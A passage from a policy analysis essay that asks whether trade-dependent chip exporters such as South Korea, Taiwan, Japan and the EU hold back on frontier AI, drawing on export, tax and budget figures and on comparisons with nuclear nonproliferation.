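South Korea's exports doubled in a year to $121.64 billion in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026). Chips brought in $62.98 billion of that, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Exports account for about half of the Korean economy.

*韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (박, 2026) attributes the growth to AI data centres, which need large amounts of memory, and to a shortage that has pushed up prices. One standard memory chip cost $45 in July and $51 in November. Ordinary memory is scarce partly because manufacturers have switched production to the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. The AI race therefore raises Korean companies' earnings even on chips used in laptops.

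Taiwan exported $96.76 billion of goods in October, nearly 60 per cent more than a year before. *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高* (何, 2026) reports that 83 per cent of these exports were in two categories, electronic components and computing, communications and audiovisual equipment. Not all of these goods are for AI, but the finance ministry attributes most of the growth to AI infrastructure. Taiwan's statistics agency expects the economy to grow by 13.28 per cent in 2026, the fastest rate since 1978, according to *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (EconoTimes, 2026).

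The OECD expects much smaller gains from using AI, and most of these are still forecasts. Hardware exporters have already been paid, so a minister who has to choose between them and AI users will probably find the exporters' case easier to believe.

The Netherlands has a lot to lose from a fall in demand for chips, but much less than South Korea or Taiwan. ASML's annual sales are equal to roughly 4 per cent of Dutch national income, although foreign suppliers make many of the parts. The company expects sales of €44–45 billion in 2026, about 36 per cent more than in 2025. Some customers are already discussing orders for 2029 and 2030, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports a third-quarter profit of €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier.

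Other countries may develop similar interests. Chatham House advises middle powers with industrial strengths to specialize in one or two steps of the AI supply chain, as the Netherlands and Taiwan did. Any country that succeeds will gain leverage over AI developers, but also an export industry that loses money if those developers slow down.

### The finance ministry's share

The AI boom adds to public revenue, whereas nuclear programmes drained it. South Korea's finance ministry forecasts tax revenue of 478.6 trillion won in 2026, up from 373.9 trillion in 2025, with corporate tax accounting for about half of the increase. The combined operating profit of Samsung and SK Hynix is estimated at 638 trillion won (about $470 billion), seven times the 2025 figure (Xinhua, 2026, *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom*). The ministry expects corporate tax revenue to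 exceed personal income tax revenue in 2027 (Park, 2026, *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*).

The money reaches well beyond the chip makers. Their employees receive large bonuses and their shareholders dividends. Taxes linked to share trading raised 17.8 trillion won more in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, according to figures in Xinhua's *S. Korea's national tax revenue rises through September* (2026). This revenue has increased the budgets of ministries with no interest in AI.

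Taiwan's gains from the AI boom are concentrated among AI suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026). South Korea's boom is starting to spread, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s AI export boom begins to spread beyond semiconductor makers* (2026), and its exports other than chips grew by 35 per cent in the year to November. The wider the boom spreads, the harder it becomes for a Korean government to find supporters of AI restraint whose income doesn't depend on the boom.

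### What investors expected a slowdown to cost

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve frontier models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI and xAI supported him. No government had agreed to anything, but when markets opened on Monday, SK Hynix fell by 6.4 per cent, ASML by 6 per cent and Samsung by 4.1 per cent. *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元，特朗普大怒，AI“刹车”风暴如何演绎* (樊, 2026) puts the worldwide loss for chip and AI hardware companies at more than $500 billion.

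A share price reflects both how bad an event would be and how likely investors think it is. If investors saw a one-in-three chance that Amodei's proposal would lead to a lasting slowdown, SK Hynix's fall implies that such a slowdown would destroy about a fifth of the company's value. If they saw a one-in-ten chance, it would destroy nearly two-thirds. Nobody knows which probability investors had in mind. The proposal probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because OpenAI had also said that it wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026, and oil prices and American bond yields were rising.

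Both Korean companies' shares were recovering by 16 September, according to the Korean news site Newsway. The companies' customers had not cut any orders. 박 (2026), in *AI CEO들 "속도조절" 외치는데…반도체 현장은 "물량 더 달라*, quotes a memory industry official who said buyers kept asking for more. Samsung plans to sell 60–70 per cent of its memory capacity through multi-year contracts, and SK Hynix has signed such contracts with about ten customers. So the sell-off is good evidence that chip investors dislike the idea of a slowdown, but we can't infer much from it about how much a slowdown would cost.

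### A limit on training or a limit on chips?

Developers use AI chips to train new models and to run finished ones for customers (inference). A limit on frontier training would not restrict inference, while a limit on all AI chips would reduce both.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of South Korea's chip exports go to AI data centres, which use a quarter of their capacity to develop frontier models. A limit that halved frontier development would remove 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 7.5 per cent of chip exports, or $4.7 billion a month at November's level. A limit that halved sales of all AI chips would remove 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent, or $18.9 billion a month, which is more than 15 per cent of South Korea's total exports.

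The actual loss from a training limit might be smaller, because customers want more memory than manufacturers can supply. Buyers already waiting for chips would take some of those that developers no longer needed. Developers that couldn't train larger models might also use more computing power to get better answers from existing ones. A strategist at Tiger Brokers, whom 樊 quotes, expects future chip demand to depend less on how often companies train new models than on how heavily people use them.

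But the exporters' position is more fragile than it appears from these sums. Memory is so profitable because it is scarce, and a small surplus could bring prices down sharply. Long-term contracts protect the makers from this only to the extent that they fix prices as well as quantities.

A training limit could also reduce demand for inference chips. Technology companies are building data centres partly because they expect models to keep improving, so they might build fewer if models stopped improving. *앤스로픽이 던진 'AI 브레이크'…삼성·SK HBM 수요 흔드나* (권, 2026) reports that the Korean industry is watching whether Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta cut their spending on data centres. If they did, exporters would lose much more than the first calculation implies.

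Who loses would also depend on which countries a limit covers. In November South Korea exported more to China ($30.62 billion) than to the United States ($26.22 billion), according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026). Taiwan sent 34 per cent of its October exports to the United States and 21 per cent to China and Hong Kong. These figures include goods unrelated to AI, and some Chinese factories build imported chips into products for other countries. Still, a ban on sales to China alone would probably hurt South Korea more than Taiwan.

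Korean and Taiwanese exporters could probably accept a training limit if they trusted that data-centre construction would continue. But they and their finance ministries would have strong reasons to fight a limit on all AI chips.

### Home-grown models

Nationalists have their own reasons to support AI. A national AI model has much of the appeal of a nuclear programme, and it is easier to defend to voters because it might have practical uses.

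In South Korea, where the government subsidises a contest to build an independent model, the nationalists and the exporters sometimes overlap. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists SK Telecom and LG among the contestants. SK Telecom belongs to the same business group as SK Hynix, so the group sells memory to American AI developers while trying to build an alternative to their models. Europe has a similar link: the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral in 2025.

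These interests can still conflict. Kan and colleagues argue that South Korea's ambitions for sovereign AI may not suit the shareholders of Samsung and SK Hynix. That could happen if, for example, the government pressed the companies to pay for domestic data centres or reserve scarce memory chips for them.

National developers might gain from a limit on frontier training. The Korean contest has a total public budget of about $350 million, far less than the leading American companies spend, and a limit that kept those companies at their current level would give its contestants time to catch up. The contestants would object if the limit also kept them behind the leaders, as India objects that the NPT favours the countries that tested a bomb early. A limit on all AI chips would be worse for them, because they are still trying to get enough computing power to compete.

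Industry ministries have reasons to support both camps. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) considers complete self-reliance in AI unachievable, but observes that governments use industrial policy to strengthen and protect their place in the supply chain. Britain's Sovereign AI unit, for instance, invests in start-ups much like a venture capital firm. An official with such a budget can support both an exporter and a national model developer, and would have less to do if AI development slowed.

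Armed forces want AI for intelligence, planning and drones. They may not care whether a Korean or an American company makes it, as long as it keeps working in a war. They care about their capability relative to an enemy's, so they could accept a limit if they were confident the enemy also observed it. South Korea's generals are unlikely to be confident that North Korea would observe one.

### Do both coalitions want the same thing?

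Solingen could distinguish between states because the two coalitions wanted opposite nuclear policies. If both coalitions now favour AI, the theory is much less useful for this, and a change of government in Seoul might have little effect on South Korea's willingness to hold back.

This is probably right about AI in general. But the coalitions want different things from AI, so they would likely object to different kinds of restraint. The table sets out what we would expect based on their interests.

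| Kind of restraint | Internationalizing coalition | Inward-looking coalition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not building frontier models | Acceptable if foreign models are reliably available | Hard to accept, because the country stays dependent |
| Accepting a cap on training | Tolerable if data-centre spending continues | Tolerable if the cap is well above domestic models and foreigners don't seem to be in charge |
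| Withholding chips or machines | Very costly, unless a bigger customer or an ally would punish the sales | Loses revenue, but could keep scarce chips at home |

So the theory might still help predict which limits a government would accept. A government that relies on exporters should be fairly willing to leave frontier models to others but resist limits on chip sales.

The reactions to the June cut-off partly contradict this, because export-oriented governments asked for what nationalists already wanted. Exporters may be relaxed about foreign models only while they trust the supplier, and if they lose that trust, the two coalitions move closer together.

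The predictions are also hard to test on these economies. South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and most EU members have governments that depend heavily on internationally connected business, so none offers a good example of an inward-looking coalition in charge of an advanced chip industry. If they all behave alike, either the theory or the claim that both coalitions favour AI could explain it.

### Who would prefer a slower race?

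Makers of phones, cars and household electronics would save money if AI restraint reduced demand for memory, because AI has pushed up its price. However, many of these manufacturers also want to use AI to run their factories, and Samsung, the largest Korean phone maker, earns far more from expensive memory than it loses.

Workers who fear for their jobs are a larger group. They include many of the professionals in the internationalizing coalition, who do the work that language models do best. AI could therefore split that coalition by bringing bonuses to chip engineers and reducing jobs for translators and junior programmers. A limit on frontier training would do little for the translators, though, because existing models already do much of their work. They would gain more from rules on how employers use AI, or from a share of the taxes that chip companies pay.

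Firms that fear a crash in AI spending have a more direct interest in restraint. *Tech stocks slide as investors fret AI overspending* (Rao, 2026) reports that fears of overspending hit the Korean stock market hard in mid-October. Samsung and SK Hynix plan new chip complexes costing more than $500 billion, and Charu Chanana, a Saxo strategist quoted by 樊, warns of a glut if this capacity arrives before the demand does. A company with that much at stake might prefer a gradual, agreed slowdown to a sudden collapse. But it would have to believe that announcing the slowdown wouldn't cause the collapse, and the events of 14 September make that harder to believe.

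Banks have reason to fear models that are good at finding flaws in software, and insurers could face large claims after an attack. A bank most needs to repair its own systems before criminals get such a model, so it has an interest in slow, selective releases, preferably with itself among the first customers, and much less interest in stopping the training. Insurers can raise prices or exclude AI-related losses from their policies, which is easier than lobbying for an international limit. Some companies profit from the danger. According to 권, shares in cybersecurity firms rose in September while shares in Nvidia and AMD fell.

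Industries that sell across borders often prefer one stable set of rules, which could lead them to support an international agreement, but they may also want fewer rules and more time before those rules apply. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Airbus and Mistral, asked the European Union to delay parts of its AI Act for two years, complaining that the rules were unclear and complicated.

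South Korea is preparing for a possible crash rather than trying to slow AI. Its industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, says the government will develop sources of growth other than chips. The tax windfall has also revived calls for stricter budget rules and a Future Fund that would save part of the money for worse years. No government in these economies appears to have proposed a limit on frontier AI to protect its exporters from a crash or its banks from attack.

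The fund could nevertheless make a limit easier to accept later. It might reach 212.3 trillion won, according to Jun (2026), in *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion*. That could replace half of South Korea's annual corporate tax revenue, at the level forecast for 2027, for about two years. If South Korea commits the windfall to permanent spending instead, a future government will find it much harder to agree to anything that reduces chip sales.

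## What have South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the European Union chosen so far?

South Korea plans to spend part of its chip windfall on building its own frontier model. Japan and the European Union are also paying for large AI projects, while Taiwan mostly earns money by supplying other people's projects. None of the four has a model as good as the best American ones, but that would be a sign of restraint only if they could have built one and decided not to.

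### South Korea's contest

The South Korean government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, behind only the United States and China. Its first attempt was a contest, the Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, which began in 2025. As Kan and colleagues describe it, the government chose five of the fifteen groups of companies that applied. It gives them chips, training data and money to recruit researchers, and about every six months it eliminates the weakest and gives their resources to the rest.

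The government has been strict about independence. Naver, an internet company that had trained language models before ChatGPT, did well enough in the first round to stay in. But its model used components from the Chinese company Alibaba to process images and sound. Naver said it could replace them at any time, but the government disqualified it and later gave its place to a start-up called Motif.

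Motif was eliminated in the second round in August 2026, although its model had the best benchmark results. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) lists the full scores.

| Team | Benchmarks (out of 40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
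| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Some people suspected that teams had tuned their models to the tests. The science ministry asked Artificial Analysis, the company behind one of the benchmarks, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. The three remaining teams each got about 1,000 more chips for the second half of the year, which would cost roughly 40 billion won ($30 million) per team to rent. Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, expects the government to name two finalists in February 2027.

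A government that cared only about reaching the frontier would probably have kept Motif. The scoring rules gave more weight to whether experts and ordinary users liked a model than to its test results, which makes sense if the aim is a model that Korean organisations will use.

South Korea's best models are respectable but well behind the best American and Chinese ones. Motif's model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index of model intelligence, the highest of any Korean model, according to 이 (2026), in *[시론] 독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는*. Three months later 47 was still the Korean record, while the best American model scored 63 and the best Chinese one 60. Eom Yeol, the ministry's head of AI policy, gave these figures in a speech that 안 (2026) covers in *[K-AI 이노베이터] 엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임"*. He also said that South Korea had produced eight "notable" models in 2025, by the count of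 Stanford University's AI Index, against 59 for the United States and 35 for China. That arguably makes the country a distant third already. About 91 per cent of South Koreans who used an AI app in October used ChatGPT.

### A larger project for 2027

In April 2026 Anthropic showed a preview of Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. South Korean officials and companies concluded that the competition had entered a new phase and that a few thousand chips spread over several teams would not be enough. The government now plans a separate frontier AI project. According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), the state would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in return for shares, possibly in a new company combining the country's leading developers. About 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips,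 and the rest would pay for training data.

By October the plan was for private investors to add 11 trillion won, more than the state's contribution, which would bring the total to about 16 trillion won, or $12 billion.

Even the officials in charge do not expect this to be enough to match the American leaders. Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister of science, told reporters in October that aiming to compete with them on equal terms would be "unrealistic", according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. He is aiming for a model about as good as China's best open ones, which he thinks would solve a great many of the problems the country wants AI for and so justify the public expense.

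On 2 December South Korea's parliament passed a record 2027 budget of 825 trillion won. The government had wanted to take the 4.7 trillion won for developing domestic frontier-level AI from the new Future Fund (이데일리, *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자*, September 2026). The main opposition party wanted to use the extra tax revenue to repay government debt (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*, 2026). The parties compromised by creating the fund but cutting 6.4 trillion won from its planned projects (박, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*, 2026).

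The frontier project probably survived mostly intact. It made up about half of the 9.42 trillion won the science ministry proposed for AI, according to the breakdown in 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The ministry's AI budget passed at 9.4 trillion won, as 김 (2026) reports in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*. If the project had lost much of its money, the total would probably have fallen noticeably.

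South Korea's Future Fund unexpectedly links exporters' success to nationalists' goals, because taxes on the memory makers' profits would help reduce the country's dependence on American AI. In the 1970s, exporters stood to lose business from a weapons programme, but their success now makes a national AI programme affordable.

### Japan puts industry first

Japan's main project is narrower. A company called Noetra is developing Japanese models for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. The government's industrial technology agency, NEDO, selected the project. Brookings reports that 44 companies and organisations, including MUFG Bank, have invested in Noetra. A national research institute, the AI company Preferred Networks, and manufacturers such as Sony and Honda are taking part in the research.

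Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, more than twice as many as South Korea's frontier project. But it intends to use them for factories, hospitals, transport and energy systems, where Japanese companies have decades of experience and a lot of data. The companies could also train a shared model without moving their data out of their factories, which matters because many of them compete.

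In June 2026 Japan's government announced a plan for 370 trillion yen of public and private investment in 17 strategic industries by financial year 2040. 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 소버린AI는?*, writes that 10.5 trillion yen of this, roughly $70 billion, is for AI that controls robots and equipment. The government hopes that Japan will win 30 per cent of the world market for AI robots, and that the robots will relieve labour shortages in factories, construction and logistics. Most of the plan is for the industries that support AI, and a small part is for general-purpose models.

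These are targets, and Japan has missed similar ones before. Elpida, a memory-chip maker that the state helped put together, went bankrupt in 2012 with debts of 448 billion yen. Japan Display, another state-backed merger, lost money for 11 years in a row.

The private sector has broader ambitions. The Tokyo start-up Sakana AI used to combine and adapt foreign models, but it is now developing its own model, Sawara, from scratch. On 30 November it announced a subsidiary for defence and intelligence work. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, says the aim is to make Japanese manufacturing and industry more competitive.

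Japan has therefore set out to lead in one branch of AI without trying to match the Americans in every branch. It probably specialised because it judged that it could win there, rather than because it had decided to partly forgo the frontier. Noetra is still training large models that handle text, images and other data together, and the methods it develops could serve a more general model later.

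### Taiwan sells the shovels

Of the four, Taiwan has the least interest in frontier models. The government's best-known model project, TAIDE, began in 2023 and adapts open-weight models from Meta and Google to traditional Chinese and local knowledge. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn took a similar approach in 2025, when it trained FoxBrain starting from a Meta model. The training took about four weeks on 120 Nvidia chips, while a frontier developer uses hundreds of thousands.

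Taiwan's government has a large AI programme, the Ten New AI Infrastructure Projects. It concentrates on hardware and its uses, including robotics, quantum computing and silicon photonics, which uses light to move data between chips. These build on what Taiwanese companies already do well.

Lack of money doesn't explain Taiwan's choice very well. At the start of 2026, TSMC alone planned to invest $52–56 billion that year, about 15 times what the South Korean state wants to put into its frontier project. Taiwan also assembles many of the world's AI servers and has plenty of engineers. Its electricity and land are limited, and people who can build chip factories can't necessarily train language models. Still, a modest attempt at the frontier seems about as affordable for Taiwan as for South Korea.

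Taiwan seems to have stayed out of the frontier race because the chip business is extremely profitable and it has put its effort there. It could also have a trade reason, since TSMC makes chips for most of the leading American AI companies and a national frontier developer would compete with some of them. Declining to fund one in order to protect those relationships would be very close to the mechanism in Solingen's theory, but there is little sign that officials have reasoned this way.

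### The European Union regulates and builds

The European Union's largest AI infrastructure project is a set of "gigafactories", data centres big enough to train advanced models. In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for four or five gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven. The EU and national governments would contribute up to €10 billion, about half from the EU, and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings points out that the public commitment fell over those 18 months while the number of planned sites grew.

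Brookings blames rivalry between EU member states over which country will host the data centres, whose companies will lead and who will pay. This rivalry also makes it harder to say what the EU has chosen, since France may want a frontier developer while other members mainly want cheap access to good models.

The French company Mistral is the nearest thing to a European champion. It releases open-weight models and sells to governments, banks and manufacturers that want to control their own data. 장 (2026), in *[유미's 픽] 미·중 AI 패권 틈새 노린 코히어·미스트랄AI…소버린 AI 경쟁 본격화*, describes it more as an alternative supplier for regulated industries than as a direct competitor to OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral has also moved into running data centres and hosting other companies' models. Brookings notes its growing reliance on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft's money and customers.

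Mistral is still pursuing better models, though. On 2 December it agreed to work with ASML to get the compute needed to develop advanced models in Europe. The same day, Airbus, BMW, Siemens and several other large companies joined a wider agreement on compute and industrial AI.

The EU has the most detailed law of the four on advanced models. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on developers who use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a general-purpose model. They must assess whether the model could cause large-scale harm, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers who sign the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, as Mistral has, also promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

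The Act doesn't limit how large or capable a model can be, provided its developer follows the rules. In November 2025, the Commission also proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI by up to 16 months to reduce the burden on companies.

Brookings criticizes this combination, arguing that "regulation without independent capability is dependence management". A shortage of investment and chips explains Europe's weakness in AI better than regulation does, though some critics go further than Brookings and blame regulation. Europe was already far behind when the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The EU appears to want both frontier AI and rules for it, which is consistent enough if the rules apply to everyone who sells in Europe.

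### Two days of American spending

Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, or about $1.9 billion a day, much of it in AI infrastructure. The table shows how many days of this spending each public programme equals.

| Programme | Approximate size | Days of spending by the five US companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea's frontier project, state share | $3.5 billion | 2 |
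| The same project with the planned private money | $12 billion | 6 |
| South Korean science ministry's AI budget for 2027 | $7 billion | 4 |
| EU gigafactories, public money | $12 billion | 6 |
| EU gigafactories with private money | $35 billion | 18 |
| Japan's plan for robots and physical AI, public and private, to 2040 | $70 billion | 36 |

The comparison slightly overstates the gap between the American companies and the smaller programmes, because the companies also build data centres for ordinary cloud services and for customers who never train a model. But the American figure covers a single year, while the European and Japanese sums will take several years to spend and include private money that nobody has yet committed, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

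The planned projects also fall short on chips. Leicht estimated that a new frontier developer would need about 3 million advanced chips over four years. South Korea's project would have 10,000, or a third of one per cent of that, and Noetra would have just under one per cent. Seven gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would reach nearly a quarter, but many companies and universities would share them. In October 2025 Nvidia promised South Korea 260,000 more chips. The government would buy about 50,000 of these, and most of the rest would go to Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver for their own use.

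Motif got within 13 points of China's best with a small team, so the money is not necessarily wasted. But South Korea, Japan and the EU would need far larger budgets to match the American leaders.

### How would we recognise restraint?

A decision counts as restraint only if it rules out something the government could otherwise have done. We can look for such decisions in four ways.

The most direct evidence of restraint would be a government turning down a real proposal for a frontier AI project that it could afford and that developers were ready to carry out. Refusing to spend $500 billion on a project that is unlikely to succeed is weak evidence of restraint, because a government that badly wanted frontier AI might refuse it too.

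A cap on national training runs would also be good evidence if it were low enough to constrain the country. For South Korea, a cap just above the size of its latest models would be a real sacrifice. A lagging country would find it hard to offer such evidence, because most caps that other countries would find useful are far above anything it can build.

The third test is whether the government gives safety as its reason for stopping. A government whose project had failed might prefer to say that it had stopped out of caution, so the reason is more believable if officials gave it before the project got into trouble and also stopped funding close substitutes. Under Solingen's theory, fear of losing trading partners would count equally. Poor value for money would not count, because a government that stopped for that reason would start again once the price fell.

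Finally, we can watch what a government does when it gets more money or chips. It should expand its programme right away if a shortage was holding it back, but change little if it was holding back on purpose. This may be the most useful test, since it doesn't depend on what officials say or on there being a written proposal that the government rejected.

### Applying the tests

| | Turned down an affordable project? | Capped training runs? | Stopped for safety or trade reasons? | Held back as means grew? |
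| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | No, it is funding one | No | No | No, it expanded |
| Japan | No clear case | No | No | No, investment is growing |
| Taiwan | No known proposal | No | No | Possibly, but it had a more profitable use for the money |
| European Union | No, it is inviting bids | No, though developers must manage risks | Not as a government, but signatories of its code promise to stop if risks are unacceptable | Unclear, since its public commitment shrank |

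South Korea is the clearest case because its resources grew so quickly. When the government planned the original contest, it was short of chips. The AI boom then brought in enormous tax revenue, and within months officials proposed raising support from about 1,000 chips per company to 10,000 or more for a single project. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, explained the reasoning in a Facebook post at the end of September. He expects the gap between countries with and without frontier AI to grow much wider, and wants South Korea's own frontier AI to become a "national strategic asset". He wrote this less than three weeks after the heads of several American AI companies had called for slower development, so the government could have cited a prominent safety argument for waiting.

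The project's opponents did not use that argument either. At a parliamentary hearing in October, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha objected that a company with 16 trillion won of capital could become a monopoly for a favoured group, and that the government might pressure businesses to invest. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* reports that Bae had already changed the plan to reduce the risk of favouritism. If parliament had stopped the project for these reasons, South Korea would have given up a frontier model without exercising restraint in the sense that matters here.

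Fear of AI has been a reason to build it. In July Bae announced that the government would train a South Korean model for cybersecurity by the end of the year. Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, connects the plan to the American access restrictions. Bae also warned that AI makes it easy to find and exploit security flaws, so the country had to prepare its defences. A government can therefore take the dangers of AI seriously and become more determined to have its own. For the third test, it is not enough that a government mentions safety; concern about safety must lead it to stop.

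Japan is harder to judge. Its government could probably afford a project like South Korea's and has chosen to concentrate on robots and industry. But it doesn't seem to have rejected a specific proposal for a general frontier model, and officials explain the choice by Japan's strengths and its shortage of workers. Its 2025 AI law is mainly meant to promote the technology and has no penalties for developers. If general-purpose models became cheaper to build, nothing in Japan's policy would stop it from building them.

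Taiwan comes closest to passing the fourth test. Its exports and growth have risen very quickly, yet it hasn't started a large frontier project. But it has spent its new wealth on producing more hardware for others in the race, so it isn't a model of restraint.

The EU has the strongest claim to pass the second and third tests, but even that claim is fairly weak. In its code of practice, the EU asks developers to accept that some models may be too dangerous to continue with. Neither Japan nor Taiwan asks this of its developers. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, adds safety duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but sets no ceiling either. The EU's rules burden European developers, but most of the companies that train the largest models are American, so most of the burden falls outside the EU. Member states might support the rules less if the French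 company Mistral were in the lead.

### Has any integrated state passed?

Singapore looks like a good candidate because it depends on trade more than almost any other country and has plenty of money. In November the head of its economic development agency's office in Seoul said that Singapore was not a suitable place to develop frontier models. It would instead help AI companies from around the world test their technology and develop new services there, according to 김.

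Singapore is unusually open, for a rich trading state, in saying that it will not try to build frontier AI. Its reason is that the work doesn't suit a country with little land or energy for giant data centres. It still helps to fund frontier development elsewhere. In February 2026 GIC, which invests the country's reserves, jointly led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic. Investing in another country's frontier developer is a sensible policy for a small country, but it isn't an example of restraint.

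Britain is spending on a smaller scale, with a £500 million fund for promising AI companies and £180 million to buy new AI technology for the public sector. It hasn't announced a national attempt at the frontier, and these sums could not pay for one. As with most middle powers, we can't tell whether it has decided not to build frontier AI or lacks the means.

No integrated state appears to have clearly passed any of the tests, which is moderately strong evidence against the idea that trade dependence makes governments voluntarily hold back on AI. South Korea is the most important case because it fits Solingen's description well and went further as soon as it had the means.

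These choices are much weaker evidence about what the governments would do under pressure. South Korea also began a nuclear weapons programme before its suppliers persuaded it to stop, so an observer in 1973 would have been wrong to conclude that it could not be dissuaded. Nobody has yet offered these states a serious reward for restraint in AI or threatened them with a penalty for racing. But South Korea's frontier project and Noetra both depend on Nvidia chips, which Nvidia can export only if the American government allows it.

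## Do the countries that control chips and models reward restraint?

The United States controls Nvidia's exports, which gives it leverage similar to what it once had through reactor fuel, but it hasn't asked South Korea or Japan to limit their AI development. It mainly uses access to chips and models to draw countries away from China, and a government can distance itself from China while building as much AI as it likes.

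### How nuclear suppliers came to ask for restraint

Nuclear suppliers were not always strict. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had sold it, using heavy water from the United States. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

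According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?*, a committee of exporters had already agreed on three conditions for selling the equipment on its list. The buyer had to promise not to use the equipment for explosives, accept international inspections, and impose the same conditions on anyone it resold to. But the list left out the technology for enriching uranium and separating plutonium. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the NPT and didn't belong to the committee, so it could sell to customers the United States turned away.

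Kissinger therefore approached Moscow and Paris first. Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without France, whose diplomats worried about joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves. Kissinger won the French over by promising that the new group would act only by consensus. In 1975 the seven founders, including the Soviet Union, agreed to show restraint in selling the most sensitive technology. The need for consensus kept the rules weak. The group stopped meeting in 1978 and adopted a rule on full inspections only in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme.

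American law also tied finance to nuclear behaviour. The Congressional Research Service (2010) lists the Export-Import Bank Act and the Foreign Assistance Act among the laws that provide for proliferation sanctions. A country that pursued nuclear weapons could therefore lose cheap loans and aid as well as uranium.

A supplier in a race can still demand restraint from its customers if it expects to lose from their success, so the United States can ask others for restraint in AI even though it is racing itself. In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union were in a nuclear arms race, with tens of thousands of warheads between them, but they still worked together to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Kissinger's staff had warned that new nuclear states would feel more independent and that American influence would shrink.

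A supplier seems to have less reason to reward restraint in AI than in nuclear weapons. American officials considered a South Korean bomb dangerous, but they don't seem to think the same of a South Korean language model. They could also require inspections and still sell reactors. But Nvidia sells the same chips for training frontier models as for running ordinary ones, so a strict limit on training could reduce its sales.

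In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that American sanctions since the late 1970s have deterred countries from starting weapons programmes but have failed to halt those already under way. The success is easy to miss because the countries with the most to lose from sanctions never did anything to provoke them, and the countries that went ahead were those that cared least about being sanctioned.

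If the same holds for AI, a supplier that wants restraint should announce its terms before its customers have invested heavily. South Korea will start spending on its frontier project in 2027. A condition that Washington announces now might still change the project's design, but one announced in three years would have to stop a working company with private shareholders.

### What Pax Silica asks for

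Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI's supply chains from minerals to data centres, is the closest thing to a suppliers' group for the technology. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories.

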